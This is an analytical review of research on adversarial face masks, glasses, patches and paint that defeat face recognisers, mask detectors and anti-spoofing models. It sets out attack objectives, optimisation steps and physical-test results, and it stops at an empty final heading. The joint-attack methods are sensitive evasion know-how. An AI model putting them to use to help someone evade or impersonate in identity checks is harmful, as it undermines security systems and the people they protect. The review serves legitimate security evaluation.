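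Before painting anyone, the team used an image generator to add the patterns to photographs, but these simulations greatly overstated the effect. The best pattern cut average accuracy to 26.2% in the edited photographs, compared with 80.2% when painted on real faces. The random pattern was still the weakest in these images and the best pattern the strongest, so the simulations were more useful for comparing designs than for predicting error rates.

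Several features of the test made evasion difficult. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and the team took all of each person's pictures on the same day. They also set each model's threshold to separate the 20 participants as accurately as possible. The paint moved similarity scores towards the threshold but often not past it. A system that must distinguish millions of people needs a stricter threshold, so it would probably fail to match more of the painted faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that covering the face would usually hide a person's identity better.

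### The lower face compared with the eye region

The best place for a pattern depends partly on the attacker's goal. A mask offers a large area and hides the nose and mouth even without a pattern, which helps with evasion. But it leaves the wearer's eyes and eyebrows visible, which hinders impersonation because the pattern must outweigh this strong evidence of who the wearer is. Glasses cover less of the face but can directly alter how the eyes and eyebrows look.

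Yang and colleagues' simulations allow only a rough comparison of impersonation across the three areas, because the areas differ in size and the figures for glasses come from a separate set of tests. The table gives success rates under combined changes in pose and lighting for patterns made using CosFace.

| Area | CosFace | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 56% | 9% | 10% |
| Respirator mask | 67% | 29% | 27% |
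| Eyeglasses | 72% | 31% | 43% |

The mask was almost as effective as glasses on CosFace and ArcFace, but clearly weaker on FaceNet. The mask and glasses both did much better than the hat on the two unseen models. Yang and colleagues chose glasses for most of their later tests because they transferred best overall.

Kaznacheev and colleagues found that placing a patch near the eyes also helps with evasion. Their forehead patch lost almost all its effect when they trimmed it from the bottom, removing the part just above the eyebrows, but trimming it from the top made little difference. They suggest that the area near the eyebrows carries a lot of identifying information, which fits NIST's finding that the best algorithms could verify most people from the part of the face above a mask.

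A fabric mask can fold or slip as the jaw moves during speech, while rigid glasses keep their shape. A mask pattern must therefore tolerate more bending, but its larger area makes it easier to use broad shapes that survive blur.

A mask detector gives an attacker another reason to place the pattern near the eyes. A pattern on glasses or around the eyebrows leaves the nose and mouth uncovered, so there is no mask to detect. Unlike a pattern on a mask, it can also affect a periocular matcher.

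## Can one mask fool the recogniser and the mask detector together?

One mask can fool both models in image files. With masks designed by Zhu and colleagues, a recogniser identified almost no one, and a mask detector missed the masks 93% of the time. The researchers had full access to both models and used software to place the masks on the faces. When they printed some of the patterns and photographed the prints, the optimised patterns escaped the detector no more often than a printed face with no adversarial pattern.

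The work appeared in 2022 at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or another attack on a recogniser and a mask detector together.

### Fitting a printed face to the wearer

Zhu and colleagues built the attack in three stages. The first makes a faced mask with no adversarial pattern. Software takes the lower half of a face from a template photograph and fits it to the wearer's face in another photograph. It divides both faces into triangles and transfers the picture one triangle at a time, so that the result looks right even if the jaws and mouths differ in width or the heads face different ways.

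The triangles join facial landmarks, such as the corners of the mouth and points along the jaw. The method uses a Delaunay triangulation, in which no landmark lies inside the circle through the three corners of any triangle. This rule avoids long, thin triangles where possible, which would distort the picture most.

Each triangle on the template has a partner on the wearer's face with the same landmarks at its corners. If a template triangle has corners a, b and c, any point p inside it is a weighted average of them, and the same weights give its new position p′ on the wearer's face:

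p = ua + vb + wc, with u + v + w = 1

p′ = ua′ + vb′ + wc′

Suppose the template triangle has corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the matching triangle has corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (2, 9). The point (5, 2) has weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so it moves to (6.4, 1.8). Neighbouring triangles share two corners, and a point on their shared edge lands in the same place whichever triangle the software uses, so the printed face stretches without tearing.

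The lips and nostrils printed on a faced mask can mislead the detector even without an adversarial pattern. They also affect the recogniser, because they put someone else's features over the wearer's lower face, which a plain mask would only hide.

### Optimising against two models at once

The second stage, AdvNoise-DM, adds adversarial noise to the printed face. In the notation used earlier, the attacker solves:

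maximise over δ: D( f(x_δ), e_own ) − α · J( m(x_δ), "no mask" )

Here x_δ is the photograph with the faced mask and the noise δ in place, f is the recogniser, and D is the distance between two embeddings. The mask detector is m, and J is its loss for the target answer "no mask". J is small when the detector assigns a high probability to "no mask", so subtracting J favours patterns that make the detector miss the mask. α is the weight on the second term.

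The first term rewards evasion and the second rewards a "no mask" result. A convincing picture of another person's bare chin and mouth would satisfy both. The terms conflict when the changes that move the embedding furthest also make the picture less like a face. Strong artificial texture may confuse the recogniser, but it can also cover the lips and skin that make the detector report a bare face. At a single pixel, the recogniser's gradient may push the value up while the detector's pushes it down, and the update then follows whichever gradient is larger after weighting.

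An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on α. The wearer evades the recogniser if the distance is above 0.7, and evades the mask detector if the probability of "no mask" is above 0.5. J is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

| Pattern | Distance | Probability of "no mask" | J | Objective, α = 0.1 | Objective, α = 0.5 | Objective, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
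| A | 1.20 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.05 | −3.41 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With α at 0.1, the attacker would choose A, which defeats the recogniser but triggers the detector. With α at 2, the attacker would choose C, which escapes the detector but leaves the wearer recognisable. Only B fools both models, and the attacker finds it only with a weight between these two values. A weighted sum can favour a mask that does very well against one model even when the other model still works, but the wearer needs a mask that does well enough against both.

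Starting from a mask with a printed face makes it easier to fool both models. For a two-class detector, the gradient of J with respect to the detector's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the current probability of "no mask". The magnitude is 0.90 at p = 0.10 and 0.05 at p = 0.95. The detector already misses most faced masks before any optimisation, so in most images its term is weak and the optimisation can adjust the noise mainly to fool the recogniser. An attacker who starts from a plain mask first has to overcome a confident detector.

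### Replacing most of the noise with filtering

AdvNoise-DM fooled both models, but the noise made the face look less natural. The third stage, which Zhu and colleagues call MF2M, replaces most of the noise with filtering. A filter calculates each new pixel from the old pixels around it:

new(i) = Σⱼ Kᵢ(j) · old(i + j)

The sum runs over a small neighbourhood of pixel i, and Kᵢ holds the weights for that neighbourhood. MF2M gives each pixel its own weights, whereas an ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere. The attacker optimises the per-pixel weights, along with a little remaining noise, for the same two goals as before.

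If three neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, filter weights of 0, 1 and 0 leave the middle pixel at 0.6. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 darken it to 0.4, and weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 lighten it to 0.65. If the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the new value stays within the range of the three original values, and an area of even colour does not change. Such a filter can soften the edge of a lip or shift the shading beside a nostril, but unlike added noise, it cannot scatter bright specks across a smooth cheek.

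### Results on image files

The main tests were digital and white-box. The first two columns of figures come from Zhu and colleagues. The last column applies the earlier bounds on how often two models can fail on the same image.

| Mask | Right person ranked first | Mask detected | Possible rate of both models failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain medical mask | 73.9% | 90.5% | 0% to 9.5% |
| Face print alone | 51.5% | 27.7% | 21% to 49% |
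| MF2M | almost 0% | 6.95% | about 93% |

For MF2M, the recogniser failed on nearly every image and the detector missed the mask in 93% of them, so both must have failed together on close to 93% of the images.

Printing a face on the mask lowered mask detection by 63 percentage points, and the optimisation lowered it by another 21, so the face print accounted for three quarters of the drop. Identification by the recogniser fell mostly because of the optimisation, which lowered it by about 51 points, compared with 22 from the face print.

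The optimised results are unsurprising for a white-box attack on image files. The 27.7% result is more worrying for an operator, because an attacker can make a face print without optimisation or access to the detector.

A top-1 rate also doesn't fully measure evasion. If the right person ranks second, the search counts as a failure, but an analyst who checks the first ten candidates could still find them. A watchlist operator would want to know how often the wearer's score fell below a fixed threshold while the detector reported no mask.

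Zhu and colleagues tested transfer to two other recognisers but not to a second mask detector, so the 6.95% applies to a single detector whose internals the attacker knew. The face print should transfer fairly well to other detectors, since those trained mainly on ordinary masks probably share the same weakness. The further drop from 27.7% to 6.95% may depend more on quirks of the detector tested.

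### What survived printing

To test the patterns outside the computer, Zhu and colleagues printed 20 of them, photographed the prints and used software to place the photographed patterns back on images of faces. Nobody wore a mask. The table compares how often the detector found the mask before and after this process.

| Mask | Digital pattern | Printed and rephotographed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mask with adversarial noise | 39% | 95% |
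| Face print alone | 27.7% | 10% |
| MF2M | 6.95% | 10% |

The face print with AdvNoise-DM's heavier noise also had a detection rate of 10% after printing. Since all three masks with a printed face had the same rate, the test gives no evidence that either adversarial version helped against the detector.

The noise probably lost its effect when the masks were printed, judging by the results for plain masks. Adding noise to a plain mask cut digital detection from about 90% to 39%, but the detector found 95% of these masks after printing. If the true rate had stayed at 39%, the chance of finding at least 19 out of 20 would be less than one in a million. Unlike the noise, a mouth and a nose are large shapes that a printer and camera can reproduce.

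The equal rates for the faced masks are weaker evidence, because 10% is only two masks out of 20, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 1% and 32%. Both digital figures fall within that range, so the optimised pattern could still have an advantage that such a small test would miss. The face print's apparent improvement, from 27.7% to 10%, may also be chance. If the true rate were still 27.7%, a random sample of 20 would give two or fewer detections about 6% of the time.

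The procedure includes the printer's colour errors and the camera's blur and noise. But software placed each pattern exactly on the face, so the procedure omits how a real mask bends around the nose, stretches as the jaw moves and may sit slightly off centre. A real mask also has an edge and ear loops, and its printed skin may not match the wearer's skin in the light of the room. A detector could use any of these as signs of a mask, so the 10% probably makes the attack look more effective than it would be with a real mask.

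The joint objective also scores a single digital image, without averaging over changes in lighting, pose or printing as expectation over transformation (EOT) would. The loss of the noise after printing is therefore a failure of this particular optimisation. A pattern optimised across such changes might keep more of its effect on the detector, but no published study has tested this against the recogniser and detector together.

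### Attacks on the mask detector alone

Attacking only the detector is easier, since there is no second term to balance. Panigrahi, Sethy and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Real-Time Video Surveillance*, trained a mask detector based on ShuffleNet V1, a small image-classification network. With full access to the detector, they altered the frames of a live video using the single-step sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the detector gave wrong answers on the altered frames.

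The attack can change each pixel value by at most ε = 0.13. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 33 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, far more than the faint changes in the best-known digital examples. The attacker must also be able to alter frames between the camera and the detector. Someone who can do that could replace the frames altogether, so the result is better evidence that the detector is fragile than that a person in front of the camera could fool it.

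A fall in a detector's overall accuracy can also overstate the benefit to a mask wearer. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever the detector gives a wrong answer. In a detector with three classes, the attack may only change a face's label from "correctly masked" to "incorrectly masked", and a recognition system would probably treat both as masked. It may also make the detector report masks on bare faces, which causes false alarms but doesn't help a mask wearer evade detection. The relevant figure for evasion is the share of masked faces that the detector labels as bare, which Zhu and colleagues' objective targets.

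### Joint attacks on other parts of the system

Most research on adversarial masks leaves out the mask detector. Zolfi and colleagues optimised their fabric mask against recognisers only, and so did Gong and colleagues, whose stated objective contains a recognition loss but no term for detecting the mask. Later joint attacks target the recogniser together with models other than mask detectors. They show how well a joint objective works and what trade-offs it involves, but not whether a mask detector would miss a printed mask.

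In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) attacked the face detector, which finds the face, along with the recogniser, which identifies it. Hiding from the face detector does not always help an attacker, because some systems raise an alarm when they find no face, and an impersonator needs the system to find the face and compare it.

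They drew adversarial eyeglass frames on photographs of five people and minimised a weighted sum of two losses, which is in effect what Zhu and colleagues also minimised. One loss was used to raise or lower the detector's face probability, and the other to move the embedding. The table gives the face probability at the first of the detector's three stages, averaged over the five people.

| Attacker's aim | No glasses | Frames with random pattern | Frames with adversarial pattern |
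|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate someone and stay detectable, large frames | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Evade recognition and stay detectable, large frames | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Evade recognition and face detection, thin frames | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Large frames with a random pattern made the faces much harder to detect. After joint optimisation, however, the detector's first stage gave a face a higher confidence score with the adversarial glasses than without them. Overall success was 100% for every person and every aim, except for one person who succeeded in 67% of impersonation attempts.

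When Singh and colleagues attacked only one of the two models, they fooled it every time, but fewer than half of the patterns also fooled the other. An attacker therefore cannot rely on a pattern made for one model to defeat the next one in the system. The experiment was white-box and digital, with five photographs of each person, so the 100% rates show that one pattern can fool both models but are little evidence of how it would perform on camera.

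To pass a system with a "no face" alarm, a mask wearer would need the face detector to find a face, the mask detector to find no mask and the recogniser to find no match. Zhu and colleagues' objective covers the mask detector and the recogniser. Printed lips and a nose might also help the face detector find a face, but the objective does not ensure this.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2024), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a joint attack still works on a second detector, which Zhu and colleagues had not tested. They altered camera images of fake presentations so that the recogniser would accept the attacker as another person and the anti-spoofing model would classify the face as live. No pixel value could change by more than 10. They used 1,000 pairs of different people from each of two datasets.

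The table gives joint success on one of the datasets, meaning that the same image fooled a recogniser and the anti-spoofing model.

| Attack | Anti-spoofing model used to make the attack | Unseen anti-spoofing model |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser only | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Weighted sum of both objectives | 40.9% | 9.2% |
| Full method | 56.2% | 37.2% |

An attack on the recogniser alone almost always failed against the combined system, because the anti-spoofing model caught nearly every image. Adding a second term to the objective, to fool the anti-spoofing model as well, raised joint success to 40.9%, but only against the anti-spoofing model that the attacker had used. On the anti-spoofing test alone, attacks using this weighted sum of the two terms succeeded 95.9% of the time against that model and 20.0% against one the attacker had not used.

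If Zhu and colleagues' noise depended as heavily on their one mask detector, a drop of that size on another detector would remove most of its digital advantage, leaving the wearer with only the effect of the face print. The comparison is only suggestive, because anti-spoofing models detect different evidence, such as traces of a screen or a print.

The two objectives competed only slightly. Adding the anti-spoofing term lowered success on each of three unseen recognisers by at most 0.3 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues still argue that the gradients of the two objectives conflict, and their full method includes a step that makes the gradients more alike. This step raised success on the unseen recognisers from 28–29% to 41–45%.

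Reduced conflict may not fully explain that gain, because the step also calculates gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image, which can improve transfer even with a single model. One of the other two additions pushes the image's internal features away from those typical of fakes. It raised joint success on the unseen anti-spoofing model from 9.2% to 20.6%. The other matches some of the image's feature statistics to those of a live photograph.

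The joint rates seem to include an easy case, the recogniser used to make the attack. The weighted sum's joint rate of 40.9% is higher than its success rate on any unseen recogniser, all of which were below 25%. An image cannot fool two models together more often than it fools one of them, so the average must also cover the known recogniser. If the average weights four recognisers equally and the attack always fooled the known one, the full method fooled an unseen recogniser and the unseen anti-spoofing model together about 29% of the time, rather than 37.2%. The same calculation gives less than 6% for the plain weighted sum.

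*Ghost Attack* (2026) moves the joint attack into physical space and targets three checks at once. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image so that it seems to appear in the scene. The attack takes place between the camera and the face, so the attacker need not print a pattern on anything the person wears. The optimisation accounts for how much light the surface reflects, which depends on the angle.

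The attack used consumer electronics to fool a recogniser, a presentation attack detection (PAD) model and a morph detector simultaneously. Morphs are images that blend two people's faces so that both can match. The attack had a high success rate across five open-source recognisers. An accompanying dataset of 100 people lets other researchers test the three kinds of model on the same images.

This is stronger evidence than a digital test would give that one physical presentation can defeat several checks together. But the equipment has to be placed between the camera and the face, which is more plausible at an unattended kiosk than in front of a surveillance camera. A mask can be worn anywhere, though its pattern has to work on moving fabric.

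## What happened when people wore adversarial masks in front of a camera?

Zolfi and colleagues had 30 people wear a fabric mask with an adversarial pattern in front of a camera, and the recognition system identified only one of them. This appears to be the largest test of its kind. The researchers had full access to the recogniser, and their system had no mask detector. In a later test by Gong and colleagues, ten people wore printed masks designed to make a recogniser mistake them for someone else.

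### How one pattern fits many faces

Zolfi and colleagues wanted a universal pattern that would hide any wearer from face recognition. They took five photographs each of 50 men and 50 women from a public collection. At each step of the optimisation, software drew the current pattern onto a random batch of these faces, then adjusted the pattern to lower the average similarity between the masked faces and the same people's stored embeddings.

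To make the drawn mask follow the nose and cheeks, the method uses a three-dimensional face model with a UV map, which gives each point on the face a fixed address, much as latitude and longitude do on a globe. The tip of the nose has the same address for every person and every head position. For each photograph, the software:

1. finds the facial landmarks and uses them to match mask pixels to places on the face
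2. estimates the depth of each point with a network that reconstructs faces in three dimensions
3. transfers the face and the mask to the UV map
4. shifts and rotates the mask slightly at random, and varies its brightness, contrast and noise
5. combines the two and projects the result back to the photograph's original viewpoint

Every step is differentiable, so the optimiser can calculate how changing one spot on the mask would affect each wearer's similarity score. Suppose brightening one spot slightly would lower Ana's score by 0.004 and Ben's by 0.003 but raise Cleo's by 0.001. The average would fall by 0.002, so the optimiser brightens the spot, even though this makes Cleo slightly easier to recognise.

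The full objective is:

minimise over δ: E[ (cos( f(R(δ, x)), eₓ ) + 1) / 2 ] + λ · TV(δ)

R(δ, x) is photograph x with the mask δ drawn on, and eₓ is the stored embedding of the person in it. E averages over different people and random changes in the mask's position and colour. Adding 1 to the similarity and halving the result puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, the same scale as total variation (TV), which keeps the pattern smooth. Earlier work on adversarial T-shirts simulated folds in the fabric, but Zolfi and colleagues did not, because they expected a mask to keep its shape on the face.

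The first test used image files of 200 people whose photographs had not been used to design the mask. The mask lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1. Masks optimised for each person lowered it by only about another 0.1, so a pattern made for everyone works almost as well.

A universal pattern can work if it moves every wearer's embedding in much the same direction. In the simplified model used earlier, where a mask adds the same vector to every embedding, that vector must be about seven times as long as the bare face's embedding to lower the similarity score from 0.7 to 0.1. Two strangers wearing the same pattern would then have a similarity of about 0.98. Zolfi and colleagues do not report testing this, but if it holds even roughly, a system could learn to recognise the pattern when it cannot recognise the wearer.

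### The corridor test

In the physical test, a network camera filmed fifteen men and fifteen women as each walked down a long corridor seven times, once with a bare face and once in each of six masks. Software cropped and aligned the faces, and the same 100-layer ArcFace network used to design the adversarial mask compared them with stored embeddings. Each person's stored embedding came from two photographs and a copy of each with an ordinary mask drawn on, because including masked copies makes evasion harder.

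The system counted a person as recognised in a frame if the similarity passed a threshold of 0.38. Zolfi and colleagues chose this value using photographs of 1,000 people with masks drawn on, so that 1% of comparisons between different people would pass. To limit false alarms, the system identified a person only after recognising them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames.

| Worn in the corridor | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
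|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Mask with randomly coloured pixels | 54.76% |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% |

A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), swaps the last two figures, giving 5.72% for paper and 4.61% for fabric. Zolfi and colleagues attribute the small difference between the materials to the printer, which could not reproduce the original colours accurately on fabric.

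The adversarial fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 wearers from the system, while none of the comparison masks hid more than five. With only 30 wearers, the true identification rate for the adversarial mask could be as high as about 17%, but that is still far below the 83% or more observed for the other masks.

### What the face print achieves and what optimisation adds

The optimised pattern looks somewhat like the lower half of a face, so the two face prints are the most useful comparison. They show how much of the effect comes from wearing another person's nose and mouth, though the amount depends on the measure used.

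| Measure | No mask | Blue mask | Face prints | Adversarial fabric mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity on image files | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 (digital version) |
| Corridor frames recognised | 75% | 53% | 28% to 31% | 6% |
| People identified, out of 30 | 25 or more | 25 or more | 25 or more | 1 |

The share of frames in which the system recognised the wearer fell by 22 percentage points when a blue mask covered the face, by about another 23 when the mask had a face printed on it, and by about another 24 when the pattern was optimised.

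When the measure is the number of people identified, nearly all of the adversarial mask's effect came from optimising its pattern. The system recognised people wearing unoptimised face prints in only about 30% of frames, yet it identified at least 25 of the 30 people. If each frame had an independent 30% chance of recognition, the chance of 7 or more recognitions in any given ten frames would be only about 1%. The recognitions must therefore have come in runs, probably when the wearer was close to the camera or facing it. A surveillance system needs only one such run to identify someone, so a mask that works in most frames may still fail to hide its wearer.

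In Zhu and colleagues' joint attack, the face print accounted for most of the drop in mask detection. A printed face may be enough to get past a mask detector, but in the corridor only an optimised pattern got past the recogniser for a whole walk.

The mask with randomly coloured pixels did no better than the blue one, but this is only weak evidence that a busy pattern has no effect unless someone optimises it. Fine random pixels blur into an even colour at a distance, while the adversarial pattern has large, smooth areas that remain visible. A smooth but random pattern would have been a fairer test.

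Zolfi and colleagues also noticed that their optimised masks resembled a man's face, even when they used only photographs of women to make them. They suggest this may point to a hidden bias in the recognition models. The corridor results give this idea little support, since the ordinary print of a man's face hid people no better than the print of a woman's. Masks made from photographs of one sex also worked on the other. The average similarity was 0.097 when women wore the pattern made from men's photographs and 0.145 when men wore the pattern made from women's.

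### Transfer to other recognisers

A wearer usually doesn't know which model a camera system uses. Zolfi and colleagues tested nine networks on image files. Four were trained with the ArcFace loss function and four with CosFace, in versions with 18, 34, 50 and 100 layers. The ninth had 100 layers and was trained with MagFace.

A mask made on the 100-layer ArcFace network lowered the average similarity to about 0.1 on that network, 0.168 on the 50-layer version, 0.182 on the 34-layer version and 0.282 on the 18-layer version, so it worked less well as the difference in depth grew. A mask made on MagFace lowered it to 0.065 on MagFace, 0.2 on CosFace and 0.255 on ArcFace. Making the mask on several networks gave the best performance across all of them, though it did not beat the best single-network result.

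The choice of photographs mattered much less. A mask made using photographs from one public collection lowered the average similarity to 0.128 and 0.114 for people from two other collections.

The team also ran the faces recorded in the physical test through networks not used to design the masks, and reported that the masks had a similar effect. This is better evidence than a digital transfer test because the images show real people wearing real masks. However, all nine networks are residual networks (ResNets), so the corridor test gives no evidence about transformers or about commercial systems with undisclosed designs.

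### What the corridor test left out

The corridor system had no mask detector or presentation attack detection (PAD), so it could not have raised an alert about the mask itself. A detector might have found the fabric mask by its edges or ear loops.

Zolfi and colleagues argue that the mask would not arouse suspicion, because so many people wore masks during the pandemic and the pattern continues the outline of the face, but they did not measure how people would react. Wei and colleagues observe that this claim, like similar ones for other attacks, rests largely on argument rather than measurement. The claim is also weaker now that fewer people wear masks.

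The adversarial mask's lead over the ordinary masks would probably shrink at a stricter threshold. Every mask would hide its wearer more effectively, but the adversarial mask has almost no room to improve. An operator with a long watchlist would probably need a stricter threshold to limit false matches. If 1% of comparisons between different people pass, a passer-by compared with a watchlist of 100 people has about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them in a given frame, assuming independent comparisons. The rule requiring 7 frames out of 10 removes only some of these false matches.

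### A coarse colour grid in FaceSec

Tong and colleagues included a face mask among the attacks in FaceSec, their framework for testing recognisers, but all the tests used image files and nobody wore the mask. The mask's pattern is a grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells, because they reasoned that a printer cannot reproduce single-pixel detail on cloth. Software enlarges the grid, splits it into left and right halves, and tilts each half to follow the face.

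FaceSec's main contribution here is to separate an attacker's knowledge of the target model's training data from knowledge of its architecture. The table gives the range of success rates for evading recognition across five networks, which classify each face as one of a fixed list of 100 people.

| What the attacker knows | Face mask | Eyeglass frames | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26% to 30% | 3% to 23% | 0% to 5% |
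| Training data only | 32% to 42% | 3% to 28% | 1% to 6% |
| Architecture only | 54% to 83% | 26% to 90% | 8% to 92% |
| Both | 99% to 100% | 98% to 100% | 94% to 100% |

Knowing the architecture helped much more than knowing the training data. This fits Zolfi and colleagues' finding that a mask works best on networks similar to the one used to make it. It is another reason to be cautious about their transfer results, which all come from one family of networks.

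The mask was the strongest of the three attacks when the attacker had no knowledge of the target system. Part of its lead may come simply from covering the face, because Tong and colleagues count every recognition error as a success for the attack, without subtracting the errors that a plain mask would cause. The mask also succeeded 62% and 67% of the time, again with no knowledge of the target, against two systems that compare embeddings instead of choosing from a list. Eyeglass frames did better than the mask against one of these systems and worse against the other.

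Tong and colleagues also made universal masks, with a different objective from Zolfi and colleagues'. Instead of lowering the average similarity, they maximised the loss on whichever photograph in a batch was hardest to disguise:

maximise over δ: min over i of L(xᵢ with mask δ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the ith photograph in the batch and yᵢ is the person it shows. This objective concentrates on the wearers on whom the pattern fails, even when they are too few to affect an average much. When 20 photographs had to share one pattern, the mask succeeded 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 2% to 62% for eyeglass frames. Tong and colleagues tested each pattern on the same 20 photographs they had used to make it, so these results don't show whether a pattern would work for a new wearer, which Zolfi and colleagues did test.

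### Masks that make the wearer match someone else

Gong and colleagues' method, SASMask, is for impersonation, with a pattern that must work for any wearer but is specific to one target. A generator network repaints a simple mask design in the style of another image, and the attack trains this network to produce masks that bring the wearer's embedding close to the target's. Other terms in the objective keep the mask smooth and close to what the generator would have painted without an attack.

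Some styles suit a given target better than others, so the method starts with a weighted mixture of several styles, adjusts the weights along with the generator, and then keeps the style with the highest weight.

Gong and colleagues filmed five women and five men wearing the masks, which were printed on paper. They selected ten frames per mask, four from the front and three from each side. They had full access to the recogniser, a 50-layer ArcFace network. For comparison, they used Zolfi and colleagues' method to make masks aimed at the same targets.

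| Worn | Images that matched the target |
|---|---|
| No mask | 1.00% |
| Surgical mask | 3.00% |
| Fashion masks with no adversarial pattern | 7.25% |
| Masks made with Zolfi and colleagues' method | 76.75% |
| SASMask | 85.25% |

The ordinary masks rarely produced a match, so the optimised patterns caused almost all of the effect. This experiment is the closest thing to an independent replication of Zolfi and colleagues' work. Another team printed masks made with their method, tested them on different people, and found that the masks still had a strong effect, although the goal was different.

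The evidence that SASMask is better than Zolfi and colleagues' older method is weaker. Its lead of 8.5 percentage points amounts to 34 of 400 images. Each wearer contributed 40 images, so one or two people could account for the difference. The digital tests support the claim better. As the number of targets rose from 3 to 50, the older method's average success rate fell from 88.4% to 69.8%, while SASMask's stayed at about 90%.

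Gong and colleagues also present SASMask as harder to notice than the older method. They used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images are, which equals 1 for identical images. SASMask scored about 0.9, and the older method mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.7. But they compared each mask with its original design, so the scores measure how much the attack changed the design, not whether a passer-by would find the mask natural.

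The threshold is a larger concern for impersonation than for evasion. Gong and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation on the test images rather than by fixing a low false match rate (FMR). In their digital test with 50 targets, 6.1% of bare faces matched the target. NIST tested masked faces at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. An access-control system would normally use a stricter threshold than Gong and colleagues did, which would lower SASMask's success rate.

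The test with worn masks did not measure transfer, meaning whether a mask made to fool one network also fools others. In tests on image files, SASMasks made on one network succeeded on average 43% to 88% of the time against four networks of other designs or depths. These rates were probably higher because Gong and colleagues used only one target, the celebrity who had been the easiest of four to impersonate, and trained all the networks on the same collection of photographs. When they tested other accessories against the same kind of networks, masks also transferred roughly twice as well as a hat sticker or make-up.

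### Starting from the target's own face

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *RSTAM*, take a more direct approach to impersonation. They copy the target's features from a photograph onto the area the mask will cover, leaving the attacker's eyes visible, and then optimise the colours from there.

The method is designed to attack recognisers that the attacker cannot inspect. At each step it randomly shifts, rotates and scales the image, so the pattern does not depend on an exact position. It also holds out one of the available recognition models, takes a trial step using another, and then finds which direction would help on the held-out model. The final update combines both directions, which favours changes that work on models beyond the one used for the trial step.

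Liu and colleagues gave an example with one attacker, whose printed mask raised the similarity to the target on every system they tried. This single example doesn't show whether the increase came from the optimisation or from printing the target's nose and mouth. Zolfi and colleagues controlled for this kind of effect in evasion by using face prints. The equivalent control for impersonation would be a mask with an unaltered picture of the target.

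More recent work has concentrated on how the masks look. NatMask, described in a paper that a journal accepted in 2025, is a printed design that people attach to an ordinary mask. VIPL (2025), the Chinese research group behind it, reports that the design works for both evasion and impersonation on four public recognition models, and that people judged it more natural than other adversarial faces. This partly provides the measurement Wei and colleagues ask for. VIPL's announcement does not give success rates or the number of wearers, so its results cannot be compared with those of the corridor test.

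### How the studies compare

The table includes two recent studies of forehead patches and face paint, because they tested adversarial patterns on people in 2025 and 2026.

| Study | What carried the pattern | Goal | Access to the recogniser | Wearers | Mask detector in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfi and colleagues | Fabric and paper masks | Evasion | Full, with other models checked afterwards | 30 | No |
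| Gong and colleagues | Paper masks | Impersonation | Full | 10 | No |
| Tong and colleagues | Digital mask with a colour grid | Evasion | From none to full | 0 | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Printed patterns placed on faces by software | Evasion of recogniser and detector | Full, with other recognisers also tested | 0 | Yes |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | Forehead patch | Evasion | Similarity scores only | 10 | No |
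| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Face paint | Evasion | Full for design, with other models also tested | 20 | No |

No study in the table tested a mask detector on real wearers. Zhu and colleagues write that pandemic restrictions kept them from recruiting people. In their test with printed and rephotographed patterns, the recogniser never ranked the right person first for either optimised mask. Against the detector, however, the patterns no longer did measurably better than a plain face print. The part of the pattern aimed at the recogniser may therefore survive printing better than the part aimed at the detector, which would agree with the corridor result.

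These studies define success differently. Zolfi and colleagues count a frame as a success for the wearer when the similarity score falls below a threshold, while Kaznacheev and colleagues count one when the system matches the wearer to somebody else. The second condition can be harder to meet, because a wearer's score may fall below the threshold and still be the highest in the gallery. The forehead patch's 63% to 72% success rate on ArcFace is therefore not directly comparable with the 94% of frames in which the fabric mask prevented recognition, and the patch also covers less of the face.

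The studies also differ in their controls. Zolfi and colleagues had the same people walk the same corridor in ordinary and face-printed masks, so the effect of the pattern can be separated from the effect of covering the face. Kaznacheev and colleagues made that comparison only on image files, where a plain grey rectangle on the forehead made ArcFace reject 2.3% of same-person pairs and FaceNet 15.9%.

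In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), 25 participants wore commercially made nylon masks printed with ordinary faces, without any optimised pattern. The study built a dataset for testing presentation attack detection (PAD).

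## How well do these attacks work against deployed systems?

Few researchers have tested adversarial patterns on commercial face recognition systems. In 2026, one team displayed patterns on a phone screen and stopped a commercial camera from recognising five volunteers in about half of the trials. The fabric mask in the corridor test hid 29 of 30 wearers, but its designers had full access to the recogniser, and the system had no liveness check.

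### What a deployed system adds

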